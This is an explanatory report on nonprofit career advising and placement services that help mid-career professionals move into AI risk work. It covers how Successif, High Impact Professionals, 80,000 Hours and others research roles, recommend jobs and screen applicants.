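# Career advising and placement services for mid-career professionals moving into AI risk work

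## What these organizations are and why they exist

Career advising and placement services for AI risk work are nonprofit programs that help people find jobs that reduce the risk of advanced artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe. A few focus on people with established careers in other fields, such as law, engineering, government or management consulting. The main two are Successif and High Impact Professionals (HIP). 80,000 Hours, an older and larger organization, advises people at every career stage, and Consultants for Impact serves only consultants.

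All four grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how their money and working hours can do the most good, and then try to act on the answer. Members aim to weigh everyone's interests impartially and to consider how large a problem is, and many now rank AI risk above more familiar causes.

AI risk work is paid work meant to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including research, policy, communications and operations. A mid-career professional has roughly five or more years of work experience, and a "senior" one has substantially more. The five-year threshold comes from Successif, which told a reader that the five years can be in any kind of work, not just one career path, that years spent on a PhD generally don't count, and that its staff make exceptions.

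An advisee is someone who receives one-to-one career advice from one of these services. A career transition is a move into a role that the service considers high-impact, and each service defines "high-impact" for itself. A placement is a career transition into a job with an employer, whether or not the service made the introduction. Leaving a bank to found a charity can count as a career transition, but it isn't a placement.

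### The case for experienced recruits

Successif began in May 2022 as EA Pathfinder. Its founders believed that many mid-career and senior people shared the aims of effective altruism but worked on other things because they lacked information or misunderstood what effective altruism work involved. They thought it would be very valuable to reach these people earlier. They found little existing support for this group and judged that the written advice from 80,000 Hours catered mostly to young people.

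That judgement was fair about the reading material but less so about the advising calls, since 80,000 Hours has invited people with decades of experience to apply, as well as undergraduates. But nobody offered a program designed around the circumstances of the older group.

In late 2023, when Successif announced a program specifically for AI, it gave a fuller argument for recruiting experienced people. Its main point was that if dangerous systems may arrive soon, the field needs people who can do the work now instead of after years of study. Successif's staff added that experienced people have had longer to learn to manage and lead, bring professional networks, and can draw useful analogies from another industry. They can also mentor junior colleagues, which the staff thought the field badly needed.

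Consultants for Impact made a similar case for its own profession, pointing to five former consultants who had moved into senior positions in effective altruism. This is weak evidence because it leaves out consultants who tried the same move and failed.

This argument rests on plausibility rather than data about how experienced recruits perform once hired. Its claim about readiness seems to me the most open to doubt.

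An operations director can probably run a research nonprofit's operations within weeks, but a lawyer who wants to analyze AI policy has to learn the subject first. Successif's program allowed for this with free, self-guided training modules in media advocacy, policy advocacy, policy analysis and governance research. The modules taught skills more than subject knowledge. For subject knowledge, the staff pointed people to courses from other organizations, such as BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work.

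### Successif's turn to AI

Successif at first covered AI safety and governance, biological risks, nuclear arms, climate change, animal welfare, and global health and development. Its early advisees also had mixed interests. In 2023 the staff drew lessons from 102 former advisees, of whom 44 had expressed interest in global health and 38 in AI safety on their application forms. Applicants could name more than one area.

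With the AI program, Successif began reserving one-to-one sessions primarily for people in that program, with some exceptions. Applicants with other interests could still get peer support and group coaching, and Successif told them it might refer them elsewhere. Its staff reasoned that other career services for mid-career people were multiplying and that their own team was particularly well placed to advise on AI. The change was large, since 64 of those first 102 advisees had arrived without the interest in AI that the new rule required. Some of them might have developed it, though, because Successif's advisors also ask people to compare causes.

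People in the AI program could attend workshops, join a peer-support group, have their skills assessed, meet one-on-one with a mentor and practice interviews. Successif also offered opportunity matching, which meant telling an advisee about a suitable opening or recommending the advisee to the employer. It offered headhunting to employers with hard-to-fill roles.

The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, also describes Successif as a nonprofit for mid-career and senior professionals with a particular focus on AI safety, and lists "concierge services" for senior people alongside mentoring and workshops. Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* addresses people moving into work on catastrophic AI risk and draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 professionals. Successif and BlueDot Impact have also held a joint online session, which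 BlueDot's *Inside Successif* advertised as having separate discussions for technical and policy careers. These descriptions are undated, so they are better evidence of Successif's direction after 2023 than of how many people it can serve in late 2026.

### High Impact Professionals

High Impact Professionals (HIP), which also serves mid-career professionals, started with corporate fundraising. Successif's staff recall that it also helped people run effective altruism groups at their workplaces. After trying several strategies, HIP concluded that placing an additional skilled person in the right job did more good than its fundraising could. In 2023 it launched the two programs it is now known for, a free six-week course called the Impact Accelerator Program and a talent directory that approved employers can search for candidates. HIP still describes its purpose as career transitions and effective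 giving, and it estimates that its work in 2025 led to about 70 new pledges to donate.

HIP is cause-neutral, meaning that it does not favor one problem, such as AI risk or global health, over others. The employers it names when describing past participants are GiveWell, which recommends charities; Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start them; the Malaria Consortium; and ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research training program in AI safety. Only the last concerns AI. HIP's total of more than 140 career changes therefore includes moves into fields other than AI risk, and a candidate who has settled on AI will share the course with people focused on malaria or animal welfare.

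In 2023, a reader asked how the two organizations related to each other. HIP's representative saw a decent overlap between the accelerator program and Successif's peer support, but little overlap with the directory. As HIP understood it, Successif differed in putting most of its resources into AI and other long-term risks. Successif was more guarded, replying that the two had similar targets, that HIP's new programs overlapped with some of Successif's work, and that nobody yet knew how the services would differ. The AI program that Successif announced later that year largely settled the question. HIP has kept its broad remit. In autumn 2026 it had five staff and was planning to grow to around 14 and become an independent nonprofit.

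### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it spread its effort over many causes. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that its staff thought AGI plausible by 2030 and saw a limited period in which to influence it before governments settled on laws and norms. Advising changed less than the rest of the organization because advisors were already prioritizing people interested in AI risk. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2026 advisor job advertisement, describes the advising calls as largely about AI safety, with a smaller share on biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas.

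The same advertisement lists "reaching more senior audiences" among the team's plans, so 80,000 Hours has also narrowed the gap that Successif's founders saw in 2022. Its page *Talk through what's happening in AI*, which invites people to apply for a call, illustrates its automated advisor with a question from someone who has managed software teams for a decade. The sample question on its general advising page, *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, comes from a new biology graduate.

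That automated advisor is the newest part of the service. *AI Uplift for Careers* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in September 2026 as free and open to anyone, with no application required. It matters to experienced candidates mainly because there are few human advisors. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* counted four in early 2026, with about 300 calls planned for the first quarter.

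### Consultants for Impact and its fellowship

Consultants for Impact works with prospective, current and former management consultants. It was formerly the Effective Altruism Consulting Network, and changed its name partly for independence and partly to include people who reach similar conclusions from other philosophies. The free services it lists are career planning calls, weekend retreats, a newsletter of suitable jobs, groups inside firms such as McKinsey and Bain, and referrals of strong candidates to hiring managers. It says it has given individual support to over 500 consultants. It is also described as a professional organization supporting "more than 1,500 consultants". The two figures probably measure different things, since joining a network takes less commitment than a one-to-one call.

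AI is one of several destinations here, along with policy, charity entrepreneurship and leadership roles. The closest tie to AI risk is a career transition fellowship. In June 2024, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $318,000 for a pilot, according to Longterm Wiki's database entry *Consultants for Impact*. The grant came from the funder's program on global catastrophic risks, which covers more than AI.

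The consultancy cFactual runs one such fellowship in partnership with Consultants for Impact. It plans for fellows to spend 70 to 90 percent of their time on client work and important internal projects, 5 to 15 percent on training, and 5 to 15 percent on planning their careers, with individual coaching. It is unclear whether the 2024 grant paid for this fellowship, and Consultants for Impact does not include it in its own list of services.

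BlueDot Impact only partly fits this group because its career transition grants are not limited to experienced people. But the grants address a problem for anyone who would have to give up a salary. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* offers money to work full-time on AI safety while looking for the right role, along with introductions and regular advice.

### How demand has changed

Far more people now want this kind of advice than when Successif began. 80,000 Hours received 2,193 applications for advising in 2021 and 9,444 in 2024, but the number of calls rose only from 831 to 1,317 (80,000 Hours, 2025). It stopped headhunting in January 2021 but restarted in 2023, partly because it saw many more promising roles, particularly in AI safety, policy and security.

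The advice to candidates has also become more urgent. In March 2025 80,000 Hours still said that not everyone trying to maximize the impact of their career should work on AI. In 2026 it published an appeal by Luisa Rodriguez, one of its podcast hosts, asking listeners to start moving into AI safety immediately and arguing that 2027 might be the last year they could make a difference. She explained that she used to answer "maybe" when people asked whether to make this move, because many of them were already saving children's lives or protecting animals. Now she wanted them to make a plan within the week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

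Rodriguez argues that AI companies are close to having their models develop new models, and that if progress then accelerates, people could lose the ability to correct the outcome within 12 to 18 months. She also says that many AI safety organizations cannot grow as fast as they need to because they cannot find the right people, and that funding is available for good projects. She relies on Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving for her account of what most needs doing. Zabel recommends influencing AI companies, working on policy that can move fast, or doing safety research that produces useful results quickly. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she mentions.

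Zabel's arithmetic explains the urgency. Suppose that work can make a difference for another *H* months and that a person needs *s* months to learn the field and find a role. The useful time left is *H* − *s*, and each month of delay removes 1/(*H* − *s*) of it. With 12 months left and 3 needed for the switch, a one-month delay removes a ninth, or about 11 percent. With five years left, it removes less than 2 percent. The urgency therefore depends almost entirely on the forecast, and someone who expects AI to develop more slowly has much less reason to rush. The arithmetic also strengthens Successif's old argument for experienced people, because if only 12 months remain, anyone who needs two years of study would arrive too late to contribute.

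Rodriguez says employers want people who can direct their own work and who already understand the field, and she admits that she can barely keep up with it as a full-time job. Colleagues who advise career changers tell her that people drop out reasonably often once they see how much work the move takes. The shortage she describes is therefore one of suitable people, and it can exist alongside many disappointed applicants. She gives no count of vacancies that would show how many newcomers the field could absorb. Her example of someone the automated advisor can help is Anca Florescu, who had spent about 15 years running operations at an education company with no connection to AI.

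A person in that position could turn to any of these services:

| Service | Audience | Cause focus | Main product | Price to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successif | Mid-career and senior professionals | Mainly AI risk | One-to-one advising, with workshops and opportunity matching | Training modules free, donation optional |
| High Impact Professionals | Mid-career and senior professionals | Cause-neutral | Six-week group program and talent directory | Program free |
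| 80,000 Hours advising | All career stages | Mainly AI risk | One-to-one calls and an automated advisor | Free |
| Consultants for Impact | Prospective, current and former consultants | Several causes | Career calls, retreats and referrals to employers | Free |
| BlueDot Impact grants | People moving full-time into AI safety, at any career stage | AI risk | Funding, introductions and advice | None; the grant pays the recipient |

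## How the services research the job market and which roles they recommend

Someone who has run operations at an education company for 15 years usually can't name, let alone rank, the jobs that AI safety organizations hire for. The services have to research the job market before advising them, and Successif has described how it does this.

### Successif's role database

Successif's staff read organizations' strategy documents, which can reveal planned work before jobs are advertised. They interview experts and people who already work in AI. They also follow legal, political and technical developments, since a new law or model capability can create new kinds of jobs. The research is continuous because the field changes too quickly for a single survey to stay useful.

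Staff record the findings in an internal database of role types. For each type, they list the tasks, the required skills and background, the organizations where someone in the role could achieve the most, common interview questions, and a way to assess whether a candidate would suit the work. They also build a theory of change for the role, which is the chain of causes and effects from a person's daily tasks to a lower risk of catastrophe.

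The entry below is an invented illustration of the method and doesn't come from Successif. It describes a research manager at an AI governance think tank.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Theory of change | The manager helps researchers finish useful reports on time. Officials drafting a rule on testing AI models read the reports and write a better rule. Companies then find dangerous behavior before they release a model. |
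| Tasks | Agree on project plans, meet each researcher weekly, comment on drafts, deal with delays |
| Skills and background | Experience managing professionals, good editing, enough knowledge of AI policy to recognize a weak project |
| Likely employers | Governance think tanks and research fellowships |
| Interview question | How would you help a researcher whose project has stalled for a month? |
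| Test of fit | Read a flawed two-page proposal and write feedback on it within an hour |

Writing out the chain of effects makes it possible to debate the role's value. Suppose the manager supports six researchers and raises the useful output of each by 15 percent. The gain is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, or nearly one extra researcher. A former school principal with no research record would almost certainly add less by doing research, so management is the better choice for her. A strong researcher might add more than 0.9 by doing research and should probably continue. If the manager raises output by only 5 percent, the gain falls to 0.3 and the choice becomes less clear for everyone.

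The calculation also depends on the later links. If officials never read the think tank's reports, producing them faster achieves very little. The entry should therefore list suitable employers, because the same job can have a large effect at one think tank and almost none at another.

### Publishing only part of the research

In October 2023 Successif put a partial version of the database on its website. It held back the rest to avoid helping "non-impact oriented individuals secure the same jobs". The worry is that a well-prepared careerist could beat a candidate who cares about AI risk, then do the job less well or leave it for a better-paid one.

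This reason is strongest for the interview questions. A candidate who has seen them can rehearse, which makes the interview less informative for the employer. Successif's own advisees get the same advantage. The reason is much weaker for tasks, skills and likely employers, because organizations disclose these whenever they advertise a job. The reason also assumes that motives affect performance. That is plausible for a researcher who chooses her own questions with little supervision, but less so for someone who runs payroll.

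Outsiders can't check the recommendations because of this secrecy. A lawyer thinking of giving up her salary for a policy job would want to know why Successif ranks that job highly and when its staff last reviewed the ranking. Employers and funders might also spot mistakes in the theories of change if they could read them.

Other researchers have published similar work. *Some talent needs in AI governance* reported in 2023 on interviews with a few people hiring at research organizations, think tanks and AI companies. It warned that an organization interested in some kind of work wouldn't necessarily hire for it soon. MATS Research, which runs the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, has published its conclusions from 23 interviews about hiring in AI safety. A reader then asked how well the previous edition, from 2024, had held up. MATS replied that it hadn't formally assessed this, but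 that its categories of researcher still seemed sound, though the emphasis among them was shifting. Successif keeps part of its database private, so outsiders can't check how well that part has held up.

Successif could publish its ranking of roles, with its reasons, and keep the interview questions private. That would address most of its worry and remove most of the downside. It called the 2023 report a constantly evolving project, but its July 2025 article on lessons from its advising doesn't mention a new edition.

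### From training tracks to a fellowship

Successif organized the training modules in its 2023 program into four tracks, which it planned to release unit by unit from November. The modules were open to people already working on AI risk and to people hoping to start.

| Track | Intended audience | Examples of what it taught |
|---|---|---|
| AI media advocacy | Technical safety researchers, governance researchers and policy analysts | Giving interviews, writing op-eds, handling hostile conversations |
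| AI policy advocacy | Technical safety researchers, governance researchers and policy analysts | Approaching policymakers, negotiating proposals, negotiating across cultures |
| AI policy analysis | Policy analysts | Diagnosing a policy problem, devising workable solutions, defending a proposal |
| AI governance research | Governance researchers | Choosing a research method, conducting the research, publicizing the findings |

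Participants could combine units from several tracks with an advisor's help. Human graders marked some exercises, and anyone who passed a final exam received a certificate. Successif's choice of audience shows what it thought was missing at the time. It aimed the two advocacy tracks at researchers and analysts who needed to explain their findings, and offered no track for press officers, operations staff or security engineers.

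Successif's current training offer is the *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, a free 17-week program for professionals in AI safety and policy. Fellows work in a group, receive mentoring and personal feedback, complete a final project and write an op-ed for publication, with cash prizes for the best submissions. The fellowship seems to replace the old policy and media tracks because its content overlaps heavily with theirs, though the listing doesn't describe it as a replacement. The listing's text is labeled as AI-generated, so applicants have reason to confirm the details first.

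Like the fellowship, Successif now emphasizes finished work in its advice to career changers. Its advisors have seen people spend too long on courses because studying feels safer than applying for jobs. They recommend building a portfolio by writing articles, replicating a research paper, joining a project that tests AI models, or taking on freelance work. For people at an earlier stage, Successif's *Career transition strategies* workshop covers common difficulties of changing fields and a multistep process for planning the move.

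### Matching a background to a role

In 2023 Successif said its advising followed an "aptitudes framework" from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The idea is that people do much more good in work they are exceptionally good at, so advisors help each person identify their greatest strengths and the skills they could develop to a very high level. Successif found this particularly important for experienced people because their strengths are already fairly specific.

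Four of its advisees show that those strengths can transfer to very different jobs. A school principal with project management experience received an offer to become a research manager at an AI governance think tank. An engineer received an offer for a communications role at a technical AI risk organization. A digital designer became a project director at an organization working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A consultant became a research manager at a technical organization.

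All four changed their occupation as well as their field, and their new roles involve coordinating or explaining other people's work. Successif adds that other advisees keep the same occupation, such as machine learning engineer, product manager or operations associate, and only change employers, but it doesn't give the proportions. It chose the four examples because they succeeded, so they show that such moves are possible but not how often they work.

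80,000 Hours advises people to look first for the "AI safety version" of their current job. The advice comes from a writer and editor who worked mostly on religion and medieval history before doing the same work on AI. If no such job exists, she suggests looking for different jobs that use the same abilities. For example, one of her manager's colleagues in his first AI-related job was a former critical care nurse, and both of the nurse's jobs required someone organized who could solve problems. She recommends starting from scratch only when existing skills don't fit, and mainly to people under 30.

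She also says that leaving a junior academic post for AI safety is likely to damage someone's academic prospects, although their research and writing skills may transfer. A tenured professor can start writing about AI without leaving, and the position may give the work more influence.

### Evidence on what employers want

The largest source of evidence is the 80,000 Hours job board, a public list of vacancies that its staff consider high-impact. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Weronika Zurek counted the skill tags on the board's AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026. The tags mark each posting's most important skills, and many postings have more than one. Research appears on 43 percent of postings, policy on 24 percent, software engineering on 21 percent, operations and information security on 19 percent each, and management on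 14 percent.

The mix depends heavily on the employer, and leadership jobs differ from all the others:

| Group of postings | Number | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nongovernmental organizations | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
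| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
| Leadership roles at any employer | 349 | Management 52%, operations 36%, policy 34% |

These figures count only jobs that 80,000 Hours chose to list, so they can't independently confirm its opinion about which jobs matter. The four types of employer cover only 1,700 of the postings, because Zurek left out many organizations that she couldn't easily classify. She also expects the board to miss many senior jobs, which matter most to experienced candidates, because organizations often fill them privately. The postings also don't show how many good people applied, so research skills could be both the most requested and the easiest to find.

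The MATS interviews help with that last problem because they included questions about shortages. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He presents the result as a synthesis of impressions, and it covers technical research better than governance. Readers can use the two sources together to test the services' advice for particular professions.

### Operations and management

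80,000 Hours tells people from operations, business and event planning that AI safety organizations badly need them to hire staff, arrange events and keep the organization running. The job board supports this, especially for leadership roles, where over a third of postings carry the operations tag and only 9 percent carry the research tag. Across all postings, the operations share is 19 percent, which is probably a little too high because the board included strategy under operations until mid-2024. Zurek's rough correction lowers it to 15 percent.

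The supply of trained people supports the same conclusion. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career review, cites an estimate that AI safety fellowships will train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 and only around 300 people for other work. Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people for AI safety and creating the organizations and events that support them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship. When it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship, it heard from only a few qualified people.

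80,000 Hours is itself a fieldbuilding organization, so it is recommending jobs much like its own. But it acknowledges that the median fieldbuilding job pays less than the median technical one, that there is no standard route in, and that fewer employers outside AI safety value the experience. That last drawback matters to mid-career professionals who may need to return to their old industry.

Operations candidates also need fairly broad experience. Only 43 postings in three years required finance skills, and 27 of those also required operations skills. An accountant who can also manage contracts and hiring therefore has many more openings than one who wants to do only accounting. Few operations jobs are at AI companies, where 42 of 645 postings had the operations tag.

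### Research management

Two of Successif's four examples became research managers, and MATS found a serious shortage in a related area. Technical organizations told Teichman they had too few senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, so organizations turn away promising ones even when they have money to pay them. MATS also reports growing demand for "Amplifiers", its name for people who support research by managing projects and turning technical work into action.

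Whether a school principal can relieve this shortage depends on which part of supervision is scarce. She can plan projects, notice when someone is struggling and keep a team to its deadlines, so senior researchers don't have to. She probably can't tell a junior researcher that an experiment is uninteresting before he spends two months on it. MATS calls that ability "research taste" and describes it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. A research manager from another profession is therefore most useful where a senior researcher is available to judge the ideas.

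There are also few research management posts. Only 148 postings, or 4 percent, combined research and management skills, although some employers will have promoted a researcher without advertising. Research management is a good option for the right person, but Successif's examples could easily make it seem common.

### Policy and law

80,000 Hours sees particularly good opportunities in the US government for people who have already worked in government, even on subjects unrelated to AI. This recommendation has the best support from employers. MATS found that governance candidates mainly lacked an understanding of policy combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Teichman's interviewees thought that people learn much of this only by working in government.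 A civil servant who needs to study AI may therefore be closer to ready than an AI researcher who needs to learn how government works.

Public institutions advertised 386 jobs on the job board, but 215 were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and hires many engineers. Policy skills appear on 128 of the other 171 postings (75 percent), and software engineering on only 12 percent. A policy specialist therefore has a wider choice of public employers than one would expect from the combined figures, where citizenship and location rules allow.

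The market is harder for lawyers, since only 44 postings called for legal skills and most of those also called for policy or research skills. Zurek concludes that the field probably doesn't need to attract more people from law, finance or data work. Her numbers don't fully support that, because the tags describe what a job requires, not what its holder did before. A lawyer who can analyze regulation could compete for some of the 890 policy postings. Nearly half of those postings also called for research skills, so having published some analysis would help.

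### Communications

80,000 Hours says people from marketing, journalism and social media can fill a gap, because insiders have written most AI safety material for other insiders. It also says demand is growing for people who can explain the subject to a wider audience. The job board shows some demand, but not whether it is growing, because Zurek's totals combine three years.

Outreach skills appear on 21 percent of postings at nongovernmental organizations but only 7 percent of all postings, or 253 jobs worldwide in three years. Someone leaving a marketing career will probably work for a nonprofit and have far fewer vacancies to choose from than an engineer or a policy specialist.

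### Engineering and security

About a fifth of postings list software engineering, and almost half of those also require research skills. MATS distinguishes between safety researchers at major AI companies, who test new ideas, and implementation engineers, who build the successful ideas into products without making the models worse at other things. Mid-career engineers may have the senior engineering skills that implementation requires, since people usually acquire them over years in industry, but the companies fill many of these posts with engineers they already employ, who know their systems. They are more likely to consider an outsider who has specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models, or a strong commitment to safety.

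For now, AI tools seem to strengthen the case for hiring experienced engineers. Teichman's interviewees found senior engineers much more effective with these tools because they notice badly designed generated code that juniors often accept. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. This forecast comes from a small group of employers in late 2025, and better tools may eventually do some of the checking too.

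The services' public advice differs most from the job market on security. Nearly half of the AI companies' postings (314 of 645) required information security skills, as did 683 postings overall. 80,000 Hours lists information security among its AI-focused career paths, along with governance and policy, technical research, fieldbuilding and AI hardware. But its advice on finding an "AI safety version" of a job doesn't mention security, and neither do Successif's four examples or old training tracks. Zurek makes the same complaint about career programs in general.

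These jobs are usually said to reduce AI risk because better security makes it harder for criminals or hostile governments to steal a powerful model. Someone who thinks AI companies are the main danger may not accept this argument, because the same work protects the company's business. A security engineer should decide whether she accepts it before applying, since her answer affects whether the largest set of vacancies in her profession counts as AI risk work.

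### High Impact Professionals' wider options

HIP takes a broader view of career changes. It counts participants in its course as having moved into a high-impact career if they join an existing organization, found a charity, or start a company in order to donate the profits. HIP also encourages people to join boards and advise others. It counts skilled volunteering as a concrete step toward a high-impact career, but not as a completed change.

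Successif also recommends volunteering, mainly to build a record that leads to other opportunities. One of its advisees volunteered for four organizations, none of which had advertised for help, and contributed expertise in leadership and measuring impact. The commitments ranged from a single two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months. The work eventually led to an invitation to join an AI risk organization's advisory board. Such volunteering may suit executives who can't afford to give up their salaries.

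The wider range of options is also part of HIP's answer to a serious objection that a reader, Tony Gao, raised on a page where HIP sought funding. Gao suggested that more people want high-impact jobs than there are jobs, so HIP might be subsidizing an existing oversupply of candidates. Nina Friedrich, HIP's executive director, replied that organizations still struggle to find exceptional experienced candidates and that the best applicant is often much better than the next. She added that people who found organizations create opportunities instead of competing for existing ones.

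Her point about exceptional candidates fits the experience of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but it supports a narrower conclusion than she draws. If employers mainly lack outstanding people, a service helps them by finding a few, and sending many more good applicants would mostly leave more people competing for the same jobs. Her point about founders doesn't have this problem, and 80,000 Hours agrees that AI safety needs more people who can start and build organizations. But founding an AI safety organization requires a good idea of what the field lacks, which is hard to have after only a few weeks of study. People who start a company in order to donate don't need this, since they can stay in the industry they know and let a specialist grantmaker choose which AI projects to fund.

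## How applicants are screened

Far more people want jobs in AI risk than the services can advise, so each service has to choose whom to help. Advising does little for someone who loses interest after one call, or for someone who would have found the same job alone. Services have to identify these people from their application forms.

### Successif's criteria

PhD years generally don't count toward Successif's five-year threshold. In 2023, Successif told a prospective applicant that it also considers competence, motivation, and commitment to effective causes and to preventing existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its staff also look for signs of initiative and flexibility, and they judge each profile as a whole. An irregular work history can even help, since having changed careers shows that a person can adapt.

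Successif's undated job advertisement *Application Scorer* describes how the organization screens applicants. A contractor spends two to three hours a week scoring applications against a rubric in which some qualities count for more than others. The contractor also notes any dealbreakers, discusses borderline cases with the staff and recommends an advising track for each person, so the application affects what kind of help people get as well as whether they get any.

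Successif doesn't publish the weights or the dealbreakers, so applicants can't tell whether strong motivation makes up for thin experience. It asks scorers to "assess potential, not just credentials", but requires them to know only as much about AI safety as someone might learn from a course or some reading. That seems enough to recognize a serious interest in AI risk, but less adequate for judging whether a hospital administrator could run a research institute. The advertisement also asks for consistency between scorers, which makes the process fairer but doesn't ensure that their scores are right. To find out whether the scores predict anything, Successif would have to follow up the people it turned away as well as those it admitted.

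### How HIP and 80,000 Hours differ

High Impact Professionals wants applicants to its six-week group program to be motivated, experienced, sympathetic to effective altruism, and not already working at an organization it counts as high-impact. It calls these criteria guidelines and encourages people who don't fit them to apply anyway. An earlier announcement also favored people who hadn't yet taken many significant steps toward a high-impact career. The 2026 announcements omit this preference, so someone who has spent a year applying for high-impact jobs has less reason to rule herself out.

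Successif is a better fit for a lawyer who worries about AI but has no interest in effective altruism, and HIP is a better fit for an engineer who is undecided between working on AI and malaria.

80,000 Hours doesn't require a minimum amount of experience for a call with an advisor. On its advising page, it asks for people who make social impact one of their main career goals, approach that goal analytically, know the basic ideas in its career guide and could excel in a challenging career. Huon Porteous, who runs the advising team, has said that it applies a higher bar to people who aren't primarily interested in AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Resources you can engage with before applying to advising*, the team is much more likely to accept people who have explored its suggested books, articles and videos. This is probably in part because people who choose to explore them are already stronger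 applicants, but a mid-career applicant could still cover a few in a couple of weekends.

The application form takes about 10 minutes. Porteous says it has only two substantive questions, which ask what problems the applicant finds most pressing and what careers she is considering. An automated system first reviews each application, using criteria that 80,000 Hours developed from over 20,000 hand-reviewed applications and over 6,000 calls. When staff are highly confident that the system matches their own judgement, its decision can take effect without a human reading the application. Staff also review many of the other applications, and any applicant can ask for a second review. Criteria drawn from past applications are probably least reliable for the kinds of people who seldom applied, which may include the senior professionals 80,000 Hours now wants to reach.

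Porteous acknowledges that screening makes mistakes. 80,000 Hours once rejected him, and he knows of others it turned down who went on to successful careers in the field. He says some rejections stalled his job searches. He still thinks the form is worth 10 minutes because answering the questions is useful in itself. Applicants who don't get a call can still use the automated advisor.

### Acceptance rates and waiting times

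None of the three services publishes an acceptance rate. The closest figure from 80,000 Hours is its ratio of calls to applications, which fell from 38 per 100 in 2021 to 14 per 100 in 2024. This differs from an acceptance rate because some people have more than one call and advisors have begun inviting people who never applied, but it does show how much harder it has become to get a call. 80,000 Hours also reported in 2025 that it had become more selective, which reduced the number of calls by about 20 percent.

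Gergő Gáspár, who writes about fieldbuilding as gergo, provides the only figure for HIP's acceptance rate. *Knowing when to invest in people, and how much (BC #17)* (2026) puts it at 11 to 14 percent but gives no source. By HIP's own totals, it had 359 participants in its first seven rounds and 569 in its first nine, an average of 105 in the eighth and ninth rounds. Gáspár's rate would then imply roughly 750 to 950 applications for each of those two rounds. That is plausible, since Jacob reports in *Lateral Workshop applications* that over 700 people applied to the first cohort of a three-day program he helps run for experienced professionals entering AI safety.

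Successif gives no figure for the share of applicants it admits, though its staff have said that the share was high after an increase in capacity.

80,000 Hours usually replies within about two weeks and asks people with an urgent decision to email. Successif aims for a quick turnaround but doesn't publish a waiting time. HIP doesn't say when applicants will hear back, but its two latest rounds each started five weeks after the application deadline. The deadlines were June 7 and September 20, so someone who just missed the June deadline would have waited 20 weeks to start.

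### Gáspár's framework

Gáspár is interested in how much help a person should get, as well as whether she should get any. He thinks programs should decide this from three qualities:

- **Skills** are what the person can contribute, for example in research, management or operations. They often increase with seniority, but not always.
- **Value alignment** means sharing the organization's broad aims. For AI safety, that might mean agreeing that AI will transform the world and could do enormous harm. It doesn't require agreement on every detail.
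- **Context** is familiarity with the field's people, writing and culture. It usually accompanies alignment, but someone can know the field well and reject many of its conclusions.

*Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (2025) argues that lack of context is the least obvious reason employers reject applicants early.

Gáspár uses the term "calibration line" for the right amount of help for a person at a given time. He considers a 12-week course too much for a professional who has never encountered AI safety, and would offer something shorter first and let those who stay interested choose the long course. He also heard of an academic who accepted a year-long scholarship to research AI governance, treated it as a side project and returned to his old research. Regular coaching, such as Successif's, is about right for an experienced person who is already changing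 careers. Programs provide too little help when they overlook promising people, assign them an inexperienced advisor or lose touch with them after they find a job.

He allows an exception for programs with enough money, which may be right to give people more than their applications seem to justify. Most of a program's impact comes from the top 1 to 5 percent of its graduates, and organizers can't always identify them in advance, so cutting back on everyone means cutting back on them too.

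This is a useful way to think about admissions, but it isn't a scoring method, because Gáspár doesn't say how much skill makes up for missing context or how to measure either. Luc Brinkman, a commenter, pointed out that "skills" combines things people can learn with underlying ability, which hardly changes. Gáspár agreed that he had merged the two for simplicity. The difference matters for career changers because a service can teach a capable manager about AI policy in a few months, but it can't do much for someone who manages badly.

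### Applications polished by language models

Moneer, an advisor at Successif, replied to Gáspár that his team had arrived at similar factors but found them hard to test. Successif's form asks applicants to describe themselves, partly to learn whether they share its aims. Applicants now use large language models (LLMs) to polish their responses, which makes the answers harder to assess.

A convincing answer used to be evidence of commitment because writing one took some reading and thought. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 of 100 applicants are committed, and that without an LLM, 24 of them and 14 of the other 70 write a convincing answer. A convincing answer then has a 63 percent chance of coming from a committed applicant (24 out of 38). If LLMs raise those numbers to 27 and 49, the chance falls to 36 percent (27 out of 76), not much above the 30 percent of all applicants who are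 committed. The problem arises whenever LLM polishing helps uncommitted applicants more than committed ones.

Jacob had a different experience at the Lateral Workshop, where LLM-written applications consistently did worse than others. The organizers had discouraged LLMs but not banned them. He found that LLM text made applicants sound alike in tone and reasoning, which hid the insights of people who might otherwise have reached an interview. His finding doesn't contradict Moneer's, because Jacob could only count the applications he recognized as LLM-written, and the skillfully edited ones that worry Moneer would have looked like good applications.

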